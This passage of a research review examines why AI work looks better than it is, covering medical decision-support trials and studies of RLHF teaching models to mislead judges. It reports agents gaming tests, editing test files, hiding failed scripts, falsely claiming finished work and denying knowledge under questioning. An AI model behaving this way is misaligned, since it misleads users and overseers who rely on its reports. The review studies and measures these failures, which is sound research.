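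The experiment used models from 2024. They could already name a relevant condition in nearly every scenario, so the greater medical knowledge of newer models would not fix the participants' main problem.

A user who described everything perfectly and followed ChatGPT Health's advice on what to do could still come to harm. Public Health Post's *When Health Advice Comes With No Waiting Room* describes a test on written scenarios in which ChatGPT Health gave the right advice in 93% of routine cases but only 48.4% of emergencies. In the other 51.6% of emergencies, it recommended slower care than the patient needed.

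A trial in China that ended in July 2025 enrolled 6,360 people, according to AI Analytics' *The Diagnostic and Triage Capacity of Laypeople-large Language Model Collaboration in China*. It compares laypeople using DeepSeek with laypeople using a search engine, with the model alone and with doctors' decisions. The trial would add a comparison with doctors, which the Oxford experiment lacks.

Lahore University of Management Sciences is recruiting for a trial of a more structured chat interface, according to Tundra Space's *Improving AI-Assisted Medical Diagnosis and Triage by the General Public*. The interface is meant to help laypeople share their symptoms fully and interpret the advice. If it works, better design can partly make up for users' lack of medical expertise.

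### A safety net for clinicians in Nairobi

Penda Health, a network of clinics in Nairobi, uses GPT-4o to check the work of its clinical officers, who treat patients after three years of training and a one-year internship. Its tool, AI Consult, checks the notes as the clinician enters them. It shows green if it finds no problem, yellow for a moderate concern and red for a serious one. The clinician has to acknowledge a red alert before continuing, but doesn't have to act on it.

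*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) reports a study in which Penda randomly gave half of the clinicians at 15 clinics access to the tool. Access went to 57 clinicians, and 49 went without. The paper gives a total of 39,849 visits, although its two groups add up to 39,579.

A panel of 108 physicians rated the notes from 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had the tool. Korom and colleagues report relative reductions in errors and the number of visits needed to prevent one error. These imply the following error rates for the main study period:

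| Type of error | Visits with an error, without AI Consult | Visits with an error, with AI Consult | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| History-taking | 28% | 19% | 32% |
| Tests ordered | 35% | 31% | 10% |
| Diagnosis | 35% | 29% | 16% |
| Treatment | 57% | 49% | 13% |

The physicians judged notes, not patients, so some of the improvement may reflect better record-keeping. They also disagreed a lot about what counted as an error, with agreement between 0.22 and 0.29, where 0 is chance.

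Eight days after the visit, 3.8% of patients whose clinician had the tool said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the other patients. This difference could easily be chance, and only about 39% of patients answered the question. Yet of the 57 clinicians with the tool, 36 answered a survey, and all 36 said it had improved the quality of their care.

OpenAI funded the study, employed several of the researchers, chose the physicians who rated the visits, and took part in the analysis and reporting. The reduction in treatment errors was 13% based on the physicians' ratings and 21.5% based on ratings by OpenAI's GPT-4.1. The physicians' figure is the better one to use, though it would be more convincing if OpenAI had not chosen the physicians.

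The first month's results are further evidence that the gap depends partly on the user. Both groups initially left a serious problem unresolved in 35% to 40% of visits, even though only one group could see the alerts. During that month, the tool reduced treatment errors by only 4.3%, with a confidence interval that included no effect. Penda then coached clinicians, showed them how they compared with colleagues and appointed someone at each clinic to encourage others to use the tool. In the group with access, the share of visits with unresolved alerts fell to 20%, and the reduction in treatment errors grew to 12.7%.

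The model and the clinicians were the same in both periods, so the larger benefit must have come from how the clinicians and the tool worked together. It can't all have come from the clinicians, because Penda had also made the tool faster and adjusted its alerts.

### A randomised trial of the same tool

A later trial measured patient outcomes more thoroughly. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (2026), randomly assigned 103 of Penda's clinical officers to work with or without AI Consult, and enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included returning with unresolved symptoms, needing unplanned emergency care, or suffering harm such as a missed diagnosis.

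Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients whose clinician had the tool and 2.0% of the others. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. The researchers had planned the trial to detect a halving of failures, so it could easily have missed a smaller benefit.

As in the earlier study, the notes improved more clearly than the outcomes. A panel of Kenyan family physicians reviewed 2,000 visits, and the odds that they considered the diagnosis appropriate were 1.74 times higher with the tool. Better notes may eventually lead to healthier patients, but someone who saw only the notes would have expected better outcomes than the trial found after two weeks.

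The panel also reviewed 1,000 red alerts and rated 92% of them mostly or definitely safe and appropriate. The clinicians followed the advice fully in only 19.5% of these cases and partly in another 57.3%. The panel thought the clinicians' decision about whether to follow it was justified in 28.4% of cases. Clinical training therefore didn't ensure that people used good advice well, although these clinicians received no extra incentive to follow it.

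The Gates Foundation paid for this trial. OpenAI gave Penda computing credits and technical guidance for developing the tool, but had no role in the trial's design, analysis or reporting.

Experts can also trust a model too much. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) states its main finding in its title and draws on 736 pairs of decisions from 46 physicians who assess skin conditions. The invitations did not mention that some of the model's answers and citations were wrong.

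Laypeople may find it harder than physicians do to tell good medical advice from bad. In *Faithful or Just Plausible* (2026), five physicians saw clear differences in quality between three chatbots' answers to patients' questions, while ten laypeople rated all three about equally well. With so few raters, this is only suggestive.

### Why the two studies are not a clean contrast

It is tempting to conclude that GPT-4o fails with laypeople and succeeds with clinicians because clinicians know more medicine. But the Oxford experiment and the Penda studies differ in many other ways:

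| | Oxford experiment | Penda studies |
|---|---|---|
| Patient | Written scenario | Real person |
| Source of the information | Participant's own description | Clinician's notes, examination and tests |
| Model's role | Answers questions in a chat | Checks the clinician's decisions automatically |
| Comparison group | Search engine or usual sources | The same record system without alerts |
| Measure of success | Match with doctors' answers | Physicians' ratings of notes, and patients' outcomes |

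Njeri, a clinical officer at Penda, told Michigan Public (2026) that AI Consult helped her catch an infant's heart defect that she would otherwise have missed. She had heard a whoosh through her stethoscope, which a parent could not have reported to a chatbot. Penda had also given the model instructions covering Kenyan guidelines, with examples of serious and minor problems. Laypeople might do better with a tool designed as carefully for them.

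A cleaner experiment would give laypeople and clinicians the same scenarios and the same chat interface, and have each group answer with and without the model. If $C_1$ and $C_0$ are the clinicians' success rates with and without it, and $L_1$ and $L_0$ are the laypeople's, the effect of expertise on the model's usefulness is

$$(C_1 - C_0) - (L_1 - L_0).$$

The scenarios would have to be hard enough for clinicians to benefit from help. *A specialized reasoning large language model for accelerating rare disease diagnosis* (2026) has part of this design. Physicians diagnosed five cases unaided, then again using the internet, either with or without a specialised model, and rated their confidence each time.

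Recording confidence is a good way to compare apparent with real success, but that trial's measure has a flaw. It averages the absolute difference between confidence and correctness, with correctness scored as 0 or 1. A physician who is right in three cases out of five and reports 60% confidence in each has an average error of 0.48. An equally accurate physician who reports 100% confidence in each has an average error of 0.40, so the measure favours overconfidence.

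### Programmers as expert users

Programmers often repair a model's mistakes before anyone relies on the code, so a faulty first draft need not count as a failure. Suppose that a model's output is correct with probability $q$, that users understand and use a share $u$ of the correct outputs, and that they repair a share $f$ of the faulty ones. Real success is then

$$qu + (1-q)f.$$

A hypothetical model is right 60% of the time in both coding and medicine, and its work looks right 90% of the time in both. Programmers use 95% of its correct work and repair 70% of its mistakes. Patients use 70% of its correct advice and repair 5% of its mistakes. Real success is therefore 85% for the programmers and 44% for the patients. The gap between how often the work looks right and how often users succeed is 5 points in coding and 46 in medicine, even though the model is the same in both fields.

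The repairs still take time, which a count of working programs doesn't include. Disappointment can also go unnoticed, as when METR's developers took longer with AI but believed it had made them faster. Researchers could measure how much the workforce contributes by giving the same coding agent to programmers and to people who can't program, then comparing both the first drafts and the software each group ends up using.

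Expertise is hard to separate completely from verifiability, because how quickly and reliably someone can check an answer depends on what they know. Each also makes the other more useful. A programmer who suspects a mistake can rerun the code within seconds, while one of Penda's clinicians may have to wait days to learn whether a treatment worked. We therefore can't use the Penda studies to estimate how much programmers' expertise would help if they had to wait as long to see whether their code worked.

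## The same model trained to win human approval

The medical studies kept the model roughly the same and changed the user. Researchers can also keep the model, the tasks and the judges the same and change only the reward. Training data, benchmarks, investment and expert users are then the same on both sides of the comparison, so they can't explain a difference in the gap.

Let $A_r$ be the share of outputs that judges approve after training with reward $r$, and $S_r$ the share that are correct. The effect of rewarding approval instead of correctness is

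$$(A_{\text{approval}} - S_{\text{approval}}) - (A_{\text{correctness}} - S_{\text{correctness}}).$$

Anything the field itself adds to the gap appears in both brackets and cancels out. A before-and-after comparison, which replaces the second bracket with the model's gap before training, also removes differences between fields. But it can't separate the effect of the reward from the effect of more training of any kind.

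### Two tasks and three rewards

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) gave the first direct demonstration with human judges. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the usual name for training with approval rewards. In the question-answering task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a passage of around 5,000 tokens and argued for its choice. In the programming task, it wrote a Python program, which counted as correct if it passed all the tests for the problem, 34 on average. The models, Llama 2 and DeepSeek-Coder, each had seven billion parameters and had first learned to imitate example solutions.

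The researchers then trained them with three rewards:

- **Question answering, task-specific reward:** the score from a model that had learned to predict people's verdicts on answers and arguments of this kind.
- **Question answering, general reward:** the score from a model trained on votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare the answers of two AI models.
- **Programming:** 1 if the program passed the two simplest tests for the problem, and 0 otherwise.

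The programming reward comes from an automatic check, but Wen and colleagues designed it to imitate human approval. In a pilot study, people judged programs by writing an average of 2.4 simple tests. The reward correlated with human verdicts at 0.59, almost as strongly as two people's verdicts correlated with each other (0.63) and more strongly than human verdicts correlated with true correctness (0.49).

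In the final evaluation, 35 freelancers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, had three minutes to decide whether each answer was right and could consult the passage. Ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to judge each program and could run it on their own tests. Both groups earned more for correct verdicts and did not know whether an output came from the model before or after the training. Each comparison used 250 problems.

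### Approval without correctness

The first three rows of the table give changes in percentage points, and the last two give percentages before and after training:

| | Question answering, general reward | Question answering, task-specific reward | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human approval | +9.4 | +6.0 | +14.3 |
| True correctness | −1.8 | Little change | Little change |
| Gap | +11.2 | About +6 | About +14 |
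| Wrong outputs that judges accepted | 46.7 → 70.2 | 41.0 → 65.1 | 29.6 → 47.9 |
| All mistaken verdicts | 40.8 → 48.2 | 42.9 → 58.5 | 31.3 → 45.7 |

The change in the gap is the change in approval minus the change in correctness. Wen and colleagues give both figures for the general reward, so the gap widened by 9.4 − (−1.8) = 11.2 points. With the other two rewards, correctness barely changed, so the gap widened by about as much as approval rose.

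The fourth row is the most direct evidence that the outputs had become more convincing, because it covers only problems that the model got wrong both before and after training. Judges accepted its wrong answers to these problems about one and a half times as often after training as before.

The last row reveals something that approval alone would hide. Let $a$ be the share of all outputs that judges wrongly accept and $b$ the share they wrongly reject. Then

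$$\text{gap} = a - b, \qquad \text{mistaken verdicts} = a + b.$$

With the general reward, the gap rose by 11.2 points and mistaken verdicts by 7.4, so $a$ rose by 9.3 and $b$ fell by 1.9. With the task-specific reward, the gap rose by only about 6 points but mistaken verdicts rose by 15.6, so $a$ rose by about 11 points and $b$ by about 5. The judges were accepting more wrong answers and rejecting more right ones, so the model's answers had become harder to judge than one would infer from the modest rise in approval.

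After training, the models were about as skilled as before, yet judges approved more of their work. Learned performativity predicts this change. Capability shortfall can't explain it, though it can explain why the models got so many problems wrong.

More training of any kind might have made the models more convincing, so Wen and colleagues also trained them with a reward for actual correctness. Judges assessed the resulting outputs on 160 of the original problems. Correctness rose, while approval rose only slightly or even fell, and judges accepted far fewer wrong outputs than after the approval training. In question answering, the correctness training did not reward good explanations, and the explanations were so unconvincing that judges often said they were unsure.

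After approval training, the model's arguments for wrong answers were more consistent, and the evidence it invented was more plausible. Its faulty programs were harder to read and contained fewer of the errors that people usually look for first. In one case, the original model's program passed 58.3% of the benchmark's tests but failed the first test that a judge wrote. After training, the model's program for the same problem passed only 26.8% of the benchmark's tests but passed all of the judge's. Judges spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs, 558 seconds on average against 540, and wrote slightly more tests, so they had not become careless.

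The gap also widened in programming, where it isn't supposed to. Every problem came with a thorough set of tests, but the approval training used only the two simplest. As with linters, the full tests made a difference only when the reward used them, and judges then became more confident and better calibrated. If companies train coding models partly on the opinions of hurried reviewers, those models could also learn to write code that only looks right.

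The programming and question-answering tasks used different models, rewards and judges, and only ten people judged the programs. We therefore can't conclude from the 14 points in programming and the 11 in question answering that code is more vulnerable.

The models may also have had no internal sign that they were wrong. Wen and colleagues tried a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activity. A similar probe had been almost perfect at detecting flawed programs from a model that researchers had deliberately trained to write them, but on the model trained for approval, it did little better than chance. That model may still have had a sign of its errors that this probe couldn't detect. Learned performativity only requires training to have favoured whatever persuaded the judge, whether or not the model knew it was misleading anyone.

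### A judge that had not read the story

The main published critique started as an attempt to build on the experiment. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2025), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found two serious problems in the code for the question-answering task. The code didn't give the reward model the passage the question was about, so the reward model couldn't distinguish right answers from wrong ones and could reward little except how convincing the argument sounded. The code also gave the model in training only about the first tenth of a typical passage. According to GPT-4o, 86% to 88% of these shortened passages didn't contain enough information to answer the question.

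This left very little room for correctness to improve during training. If 87% of the questions were unanswerable, a perfect reader who guessed at those would be right

$$0.13 + 0.87 \times 0.5 \approx 56\%$$

of the time, and the model had started at about 52%. When Chandna and colleagues repeated the training, their models learned to choose the same letter, always A or always B, for about 98% of questions.

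They then gave both models the full passage, switched to the newer Llama 3.1, and asked it to reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% as the reward rose, so training for approval had now taught the model to do the task. In another run, they kept the new model and prompts but shortened the passages again. Accuracy stayed close to chance while the reward rose. They define reward hacking as accuracy falling while the reward rises, so this run didn't meet that definition, but the reward was still rising for something other than correct answers.

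Wen and colleagues told their critics that they left the information out deliberately, because people with limited time can't check long passages either. Chandna and colleagues reply that the original paper never mentions the omission, although it presents its training as standard practice. They are right that the paper should have told readers. However, a judge who hasn't read the story is quite a good model of a judge who can't check the work. The question-answering result supports the claim that a model learns to persuade when it can't find the answer and its judge can't check what it says, which is narrower than the claim in the original paper's title.

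The critique weakens the programming result less. About a third of the problem descriptions were cut short, and programs were limited to 384 tokens. This might have encouraged the model to write dense code, which would be harder to read even if the model had learned nothing about judges. But it doesn't obviously explain why more wrong programs passed the tests that people wrote. Chandna and colleagues did not rerun the programming experiment or repeat any of the human judging, and they tested only one of the three rewards. They accept that training on human feedback gives models an incentive to mislead, but object that this experiment doesn't show how strong the incentive is in ordinary training.

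Fluri also co-wrote *Position: Anthropomorphic Misalignment Research Needs Stronger Evidence* (Gupta, Nutter and colleagues, 2026), which argues more broadly that many studies of human-like misbehaviour in AI are too weak to support critical safety decisions.

### Small models, short deadlines and unusual rewards

Wen and colleagues used two models that were small and old even in 2024. A more capable model might earn approval by being right, as Llama 3.1 did once it could read the passage, but it might also be better at defending wrong answers.

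*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) offers indirect evidence from larger models. Among models with the same later training, the larger ones made more accurate claims. Among leading commercial models, which differ in both size and training, accuracy varied widely. GPT-3.5's share of inaccurate claims was about 13 percentage points lower than that of GPT-4.5, which was released more than two years later. The instruction that made the most persuasive models even more persuasive also made them less accurate. These results don't replicate the experiment, because instructing a model differs from rewarding it and the companies' training differed in many ways, but they do suggest that size alone won't remove the conflict between persuading people and being accurate.

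The judges also had only three minutes, though most people would need about a quarter of an hour to read a 5,000-token passage. Even before the approval training, they were wrong about 41% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. Judges with an hour would presumably have accepted fewer wrong answers, but Wen and colleagues did not vary the time or the judges' ability. They point out that the ratings developers collect often come from anonymous users who spend perhaps a minute on each. The experiment therefore imitates that kind of feedback fairly well, but it is a poor guide to expert review.

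It is less clear how closely the rewards resemble those used in commercial training. Chatbot Arena votes are a widely accepted source of human preferences, but no serious developer would reward code for passing just two easy tests. Developers also have better ways to judge output, such as rubrics for prose and trained graders for mathematical proofs, though these can still miss errors.

*Machine Bullshit* (2025) also compared a model before and after RLHF, but on other kinds of text. The share of responses that received the top satisfaction rating rose by 48%, to more than 80%. In a marketplace test, all four kinds of misleading language became more common: empty rhetoric, weasel words, unverified claims and paltering (misleading people with statements that are literally true). In a test of political neutrality, weasel words increased by around 9.8% and empty rhetoric by 6.1%. This supports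 the finding outside question answering and programming, but misleading language is not the same as failure at a task, so these figures can't be compared with Wen and colleagues' gap.

### Before and after reinforcement learning in larger models

In *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026) tested much larger models for specification gaming, which means scoring well in a way that the developer or user did not intend. Their open suite has eight settings, each of which gives the model an opportunity to do this. Three involve coding or command-line work, and five involve other work, such as customer service, sales and sorting email.

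The comparison used four pairs of openly available models, such as DeepSeek V3 and DeepSeek-R1. Each pair had a model before RL and a later model that a developer had trained from it. The later model gamed the task more often in every pair, with relative increases of 32% to 170%. On average, the rate rose by 43% in the non-coding settings and 301% in the coding ones.

These relative increases can mislead because they depend on the starting rates. In a hypothetical case, a rate that rises by 301% might go from 5% to 20%, while one that rises by 43% might go from 30% to 43%. Those increases are nearly the same in percentage points, at 15 and 13.

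Even so, the result suggests that verifiable rewards, and not only approval rewards, can teach models to game their tasks. All the later models had been trained with verifiable rewards on mathematics and code, and only some had also been trained with reward models on other tasks, yet gaming increased most in coding. It also increased in the non-coding settings, which suggests that habits spread from one field to others. That would hide part of RL's effect in a comparison between fields.

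The comparison has weaknesses of its own. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues did not train the models, so they could not change one reward and keep everything else the same. In the fourth pair, the later model's training also included a method that learns directly from preferences, without RL. Some of the earlier models could not get far enough in the harder settings to game them, so part of the increase may reflect greater skill. The researchers also can't tell whether developers had rewarded similar gaming during training, or whether learning to reason at length makes models more likely to find ways to game a setting.

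One of their tests helps distinguish gaming from lack of skill. In a data-entry setting, the file describing one task was empty, but the check accepted any answer in the right format. Some models invented an answer. When the researchers told models to skip any task they couldn't solve, the rate of gaming fell below 3% for every model except Grok 4, whose rate fell to 7%. The models could evidently recognise that something was missing, so lack of skill can't explain most of the earlier inventions. Letting models skip tasks worked less well in the two settings where they had to write code and one of the tests demanded a wrong answer.

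### MIRI's review of the evidence

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a US organisation that has long warned of catastrophe from advanced AI, reviewed other researchers' evidence in September 2026. Its report, *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), describes the basic case for reinforcement learning (RL) as a cause of gaming as "almost tautologically true", since training strengthens gaming if it scores well.

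That argument establishes the direction of the effect but not its size. Rogero also cites a study by OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deceptive behaviour. The study examined what OpenAI's o3 did when the user's instructions conflicted with what the grader would reward. The model tended towards the rewarded behaviour, and did so more strongly as training went on. This is closer to Wen and colleagues' design than a comparison of finished products would be, because it follows one model through training.

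RL is not the only possible cause. Rogero describes a system trained on labelled chest scans, without RL, to detect pneumonia. It learned to recognise scans from hospitals with more pneumonia cases, and did much worse on unfamiliar scans. So a model can learn a misleading shortcut whenever the shortcut predicts the answer in its training data. The results on capability are mixed too. Two of the studies he cites found that more capable models generally game tests more, though one found exceptions among GPT models and the other among Claude models. A third study found that more capable models game tests less.

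Approval training can even reduce bad behaviour. Rogero reports that a model trained by Anthropic's researchers learned to game its tasks and also became more deceptive in other ways. Training with human feedback then removed this behaviour from casual chats but not from more complex tasks. The model may have learned to behave well mainly in the situations that the feedback covered. A buyer who tried it only in conversation would then think it better behaved than it is.

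### From a mechanism to a share of the gap

These experiments make it very likely that rewarding approval can widen the demo-to-deployment gap, but they don't show how much of the gap in commercial products comes from this. Wen and colleagues' gap widened by 11 percentage points. If AI advice in some field looked right 30 points more often than it was, we couldn't use their result to attribute 11 of those points to approval rewards. Their figure depends on a small model, judges who had three minutes and a reward model without access to the passage. With the full passage, the same general kind of reward made the model more accurate.

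Evidence from ordinary use doesn't supply the missing share either. Rogero cites an analysis of real coding sessions by Transluce, a research group, which looked for agents that lied about their success or weakened the checks on their work. The analysis classed nearly 2% of the transcripts as severe cases. That figure measures how often the behaviour occurs, not which part of training produced it.

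To estimate how much of the gap between apparent and real success comes from approval training, a company could train two copies of a current model, one with the usual approval rewards and one without. Independent experts would measure apparent and real success for both copies. If the rewards widened the gap by 3 points in a field where the total gap was 30 points, they would account for a tenth of it. The company would have to repeat the measurement in other fields, because the same rewards could have a much larger effect where the people giving approval missed more of the errors.

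## Research agents that admit unfinished work when asked

Anyone can ask an agent whether it has finished its work. Ryan Greenblatt did so while using Claude Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 for research and software projects, and described the results in April 2026 for Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. The agents often skipped parts of a task and then claimed to have finished. In their reports, they listed at length what they had done, sometimes with tick marks, and played down or omitted what they had skipped.

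Greenblatt calls this apparent-success-seeking, meaning that a model tries to appear to have done well across many kinds of work, possibly at the expense of its other goals. He suspects that training rewarded a jumble of habits that make work look good, and he doesn't think the behavior is sabotage or a single deliberate plan. He proposes that poor grading of hard-to-check tasks is to blame, but he did not test this.

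### Large, unusual and hard to check

Greenblatt saw these problems mostly on large or difficult tasks, tasks unlike standard software engineering, and tasks that a program can't easily check. A long research project usually has all three properties. It gives an agent many chances to fail, it differs from the work that AI companies train their models on most, and no test suite can check whether its conclusions are sound. Lack of skill, neglect and badly judged rewards would therefore all predict trouble there, as they do in comparisons between whole fields.

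Separating these explanations would require tasks with only some of the properties. Translating a large code library with thousands of tests into another programming language is a big job, but standard and easy to check. Choosing between two designs for an experiment is short, but unusual and hard to check.

Greenblatt relied mostly on his own experience, which was unusual in that he often left agents to work alone for long periods on tasks near the limit of their abilities. He expects people who work closely with an agent on ordinary software to see far fewer of these problems. For many of his examples, he isn't sure how much was lack of ability and how much was misalignment, meaning that the agent wasn't really trying to do what he wanted.

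### Asking the agent that did the work

The agents' answers to direct questions are more useful evidence. The same agent gave two accounts of the same work, so differences between fields or tasks can't explain why the accounts differed. When Greenblatt asked an agent whether it had completed the full instructions, it typically told him at once that it hadn't. Agents also named faults that they had not volunteered:

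| Task | What the agent first reported | What it said when he asked |
|---|---|---|
| Build a set of questions that take several steps to answer | It showed a tidy sample and mentioned no problem | The questions gave away an intermediate answer |
| Merge several solutions to a problem with a numerical score | It described them without clearly flagging any cheating | One solution had cheated to get its high score |
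| Set up computers with an existing script, which printed errors | The task was done | The script had failed |
| Rewrite a program so that it could work asynchronously and allow interruptions | It had taken an "additive approach" that kept the old version | It had not carried out the rewrite |

In the last case, the agent had written new versions of most functions, but the program still used the old ones. The existing tests passed because they ran the old code.

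The question "do you notice any issues?" contains no information about what is wrong with a dataset. If an agent can say what is wrong when asked, it must have been able to detect the fault from what it already had.

That doesn't prove the agent had noticed the fault earlier and kept quiet, since the question may have prompted it to examine its work for the first time. The failed script is a stronger case because the error messages were already in the output the agent received. Greenblatt concluded that the agent knew about the failure and didn't mention it. He is less sure how aware agents were that they had left his instructions incomplete.

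Agents weren't always honest when asked for direct confirmation either. Greenblatt tried a setup that let agents stop only after they said they had completed a checklist, and they sometimes said so falsely. In another case, an agent blamed time constraints that didn't exist, then agreed under questioning that it had been looking for an excuse to stop. He gives such explanations little more weight than another AI's reading of the transcript. Unlike unfinished work, an agent's account of its motives can't be checked.

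### When the question suggests the answer

A pointed question may prompt an admission even when nothing is wrong. Greenblatt mentions one agent that took a request to look for issues as a hint that there was one, and repeatedly asked him where it was, though there was none. *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026) describes a control model, with no hidden behaviour implanted by researchers, that still produced a specific, sinister-sounding confession whose details came largely from the question.

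Control questions can show how much of an answer is due to how the question is asked. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) tested ways to detect lies in models they had trained to hide something. They asked each model about what it was hiding, and also asked questions of the same form about things it had no reason to hide. For example, they also asked a model that was hiding a belief about the user's gender whether it knew the user's age or hair colour.

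For an agent's work, the equivalent control is to ask the same question about finished and unfinished jobs. Let $a_1$ be the share of unfinished jobs on which the agent admits that something is missing, and $a_0$ the share of finished jobs on which it says the same. If half of all jobs are unfinished, the probability that an admission is true is

$$\frac{a_1}{a_1+a_0}.$$

Two invented agents show why both rates matter:

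| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Admits a problem when the work is unfinished | 90% | 90% |
| Admits a problem when the work is finished | 10% | 85% |
| Chance that the work is unfinished, after an admission | 90% | 51% |
| Chance that the work is unfinished, after a denial | 10% | 40% |

Someone who questioned the agents only about unfinished work would find them equally candid. But the user learns almost nothing from agent B's admission, because it raises the probability of unfinished work only from 50% to 51%. With 20 jobs of each kind, agent A's difference of 80 points would be unmistakable. Even with 100 of each, agent B's difference of 5 points could easily be due to chance, because its standard error would be nearly 5 points.

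The finished and unfinished jobs should be attempts at the same tasks, sorted by someone who doesn't see the agent's answers. The agent should answer once from its existing record, without reopening its files, and again after it has had a chance to look at them. A fresh copy of the model should also read the record and answer. If the copy does equally well, the agent's admission shows only that the record contained the evidence.

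Greenblatt doesn't report how often agents admitted to problems in finished work, so his account lacks this control. But an agent that only wanted to agree with him would have been unlikely to guess the actual fault in the dataset, so a correct and specific admission is better evidence than a yes when an agent is asked whether anything is missing.

Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, come close to the control, but they questioned a reviewer instead of the agent that did the work. They used real conversations between developers and coding agents. One researcher labeled the claims in each agent's report by checking them against the record of its work, and another verified the labels. They then gave GPT-6 Astra the reports and records and asked whether it could find any unfaithful claims, meaning ones that were false or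 went beyond the evidence.

Astra flagged 60% of the unfaithful claims and 4% of the faithful ones. With a procedure based on common kinds of false claim, it flagged 87% and 2%. So a pointed question doesn't have to produce many false alarms, at least when this model reviews another agent's work.

### Training a model to confess

OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a more systematic way to ask. OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking as follows:

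1. The model answers the user as usual.
2. A further instruction asks it for a "confession", a report on that answer.
3. The model lists everything the answer should have achieved, assesses whether it did, and notes any uncertainties.
4. A separate reward model scores the confession for honesty. This score has no effect on the reward for the answer, so the model loses nothing by admitting a fault.

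In one example, a user wanted a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model wrote in its reasoning that the counts might not be exact, but still put a number after each sentence as if it had met the requirement. It admitted the failure in its confession.

OpenAI tested the model on tasks it had designed to induce bad behaviour. On average, the model broke its instructions and then failed to confess in 4.4% of all cases. The share of violations that went unconfessed also depends on how often the model broke its instructions. It confessed to nine in ten violations if it broke them in 44% of cases, but to only half if it broke them in 8.8%. The 4.4% also excludes false confessions, which OpenAI counts separately, so it isn't enough on its own to judge how informative a confession is.

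In another experiment, OpenAI used a weak judge to reward both answers and confessions. The model's answers became less accurate as it learned to exploit the judge, but its confessions became more accurate, and by the end it confessed to nearly all its violations. This suggests that a model can exploit a poor reward and still report this accurately if the report is rewarded separately.

Confessions from a model trained to confess don't show that an ordinary model knows about its faults when it claims success, because the training may also have taught the model to check its work more carefully. OpenAI says that nearly all the missed confessions came from genuine confusion, such as ambiguous instructions or a mistake the model hadn't noticed. More honesty training would do little to fix such mistakes.

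The method may also work less well on tasks that are hard to check, because a report that finds no problems can be as hard to verify as the work itself. OpenAI responds that giving a truthful account is usually easier for a model than inventing a false one that satisfies the judge. The company calls the work a proof of concept and did not train models with the method at large scale.

Some evidence suggests that this kind of honesty carries over to other situations. *Split Personality Training* (2026) describes earlier research in which models trained to admit simple factual mistakes also admitted to hidden objectives. But training can also teach denial. Cooney and colleagues trained a model to believe that its user was female. The model used feminine forms when it translated the user's sentences into French, but when asked, it denied having any information about the user's gender.

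### Noticing a fault and mentioning it

An honest agent might still report its work inaccurately because it is poor at assessing that work. A reader of the Redwood Research post commented that telling users about a missing capability is itself a capability that today's models largely lack. On this view, a false claim of success can come from a lack of capability even when the agent could have found the fault if asked.

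Let $d$ be the probability that an agent notices a failure before it reports, and $r$ the probability that it mentions a failure it has noticed. The share of failures that it presents as successes or leaves undisclosed is then

$$c = 1 - dr.$$

An agent that notices one failure in five and reports every one it notices has a $c$ of 0.8, as does an agent that notices every failure but reports only one in five. The first agent needs to get better at finding failures, while the second needs a reason to report them.

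Ozer and Nti (2026), in *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*, provide evidence about both numbers. They gave agents 20 small coding tasks, each with five tests, one of which contradicted the written specification. For example, one function had to ignore capital letters and punctuation when checking for palindromes, but a test required it to reject "A man, a plan, a canal: Panama". Ozer and Nti counted an agent as cheating if it edited the test file or wrote code that passed the contradictory test.

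GPT-5.6 Sol cheated in 86% of its attempts, a Qwen model in 69% and a DeepSeek model in 65%. They recognised the conflict in their reasoning in 95% of cases but clearly disclosed it in their reports in only 27%, so poor self-assessment can't explain most of the omissions. If agents disclosed only conflicts they had recognised, $d$ was 0.95 and $r$ was 0.27 ÷ 0.95, or about 0.28.

The instructions created some of the trouble, because they required agents to follow the specification but also made passing every test the condition for acceptance. Adding one sentence that gave the specification priority eliminated cheating in 280 further attempts. Unclear priorities may explain why the agents chose to satisfy the tests, but not why they failed to mention the conflict.

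In other cases, the agent doesn't seem to have noticed that its work is unfinished. Yang and colleagues describe an agent that tried to fix a database with missing tables and reported that its change ensured the tables would exist. The agent re-examined its code only after the user restarted the server and got the same errors. It then found that the code was discarding every command for creating the tables.

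Agents can also be badly wrong when researchers ask how likely they are to succeed. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) found that some agents predicted success 77% of the time but succeeded only 22% of the time. Asking them to look for bugs brought their estimates closest to their actual success rates. They may have found more of their mistakes. But the prompt may instead have made them less confident about good and bad work alike, much as agent B admits to problems almost regardless of whether there are any. That would also bring their average estimate closer to their success rate.

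Self-assessment seems especially weak when the data contain no real pattern. In *Sanity Checks for Agentic Data Science* (2026), a supervising agent estimated how often repeating an analysis with slightly different choices would give a more positive conclusion. Its estimates had a correlation of 0.34 with the actual results when the data contained a real pattern and 0.18 when they didn't.

Agents sometimes don't check whether they have finished a task. *Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions* (2026) describes Gemini 3.1 Pro returning an item to an online shop. The researchers had forged the message confirming the return, and the agent declared the job finished without checking the order's status. Four of the six text-based agents declared completion in 99% to 100% of the altered runs, and 54% to 85% of those runs had failed.

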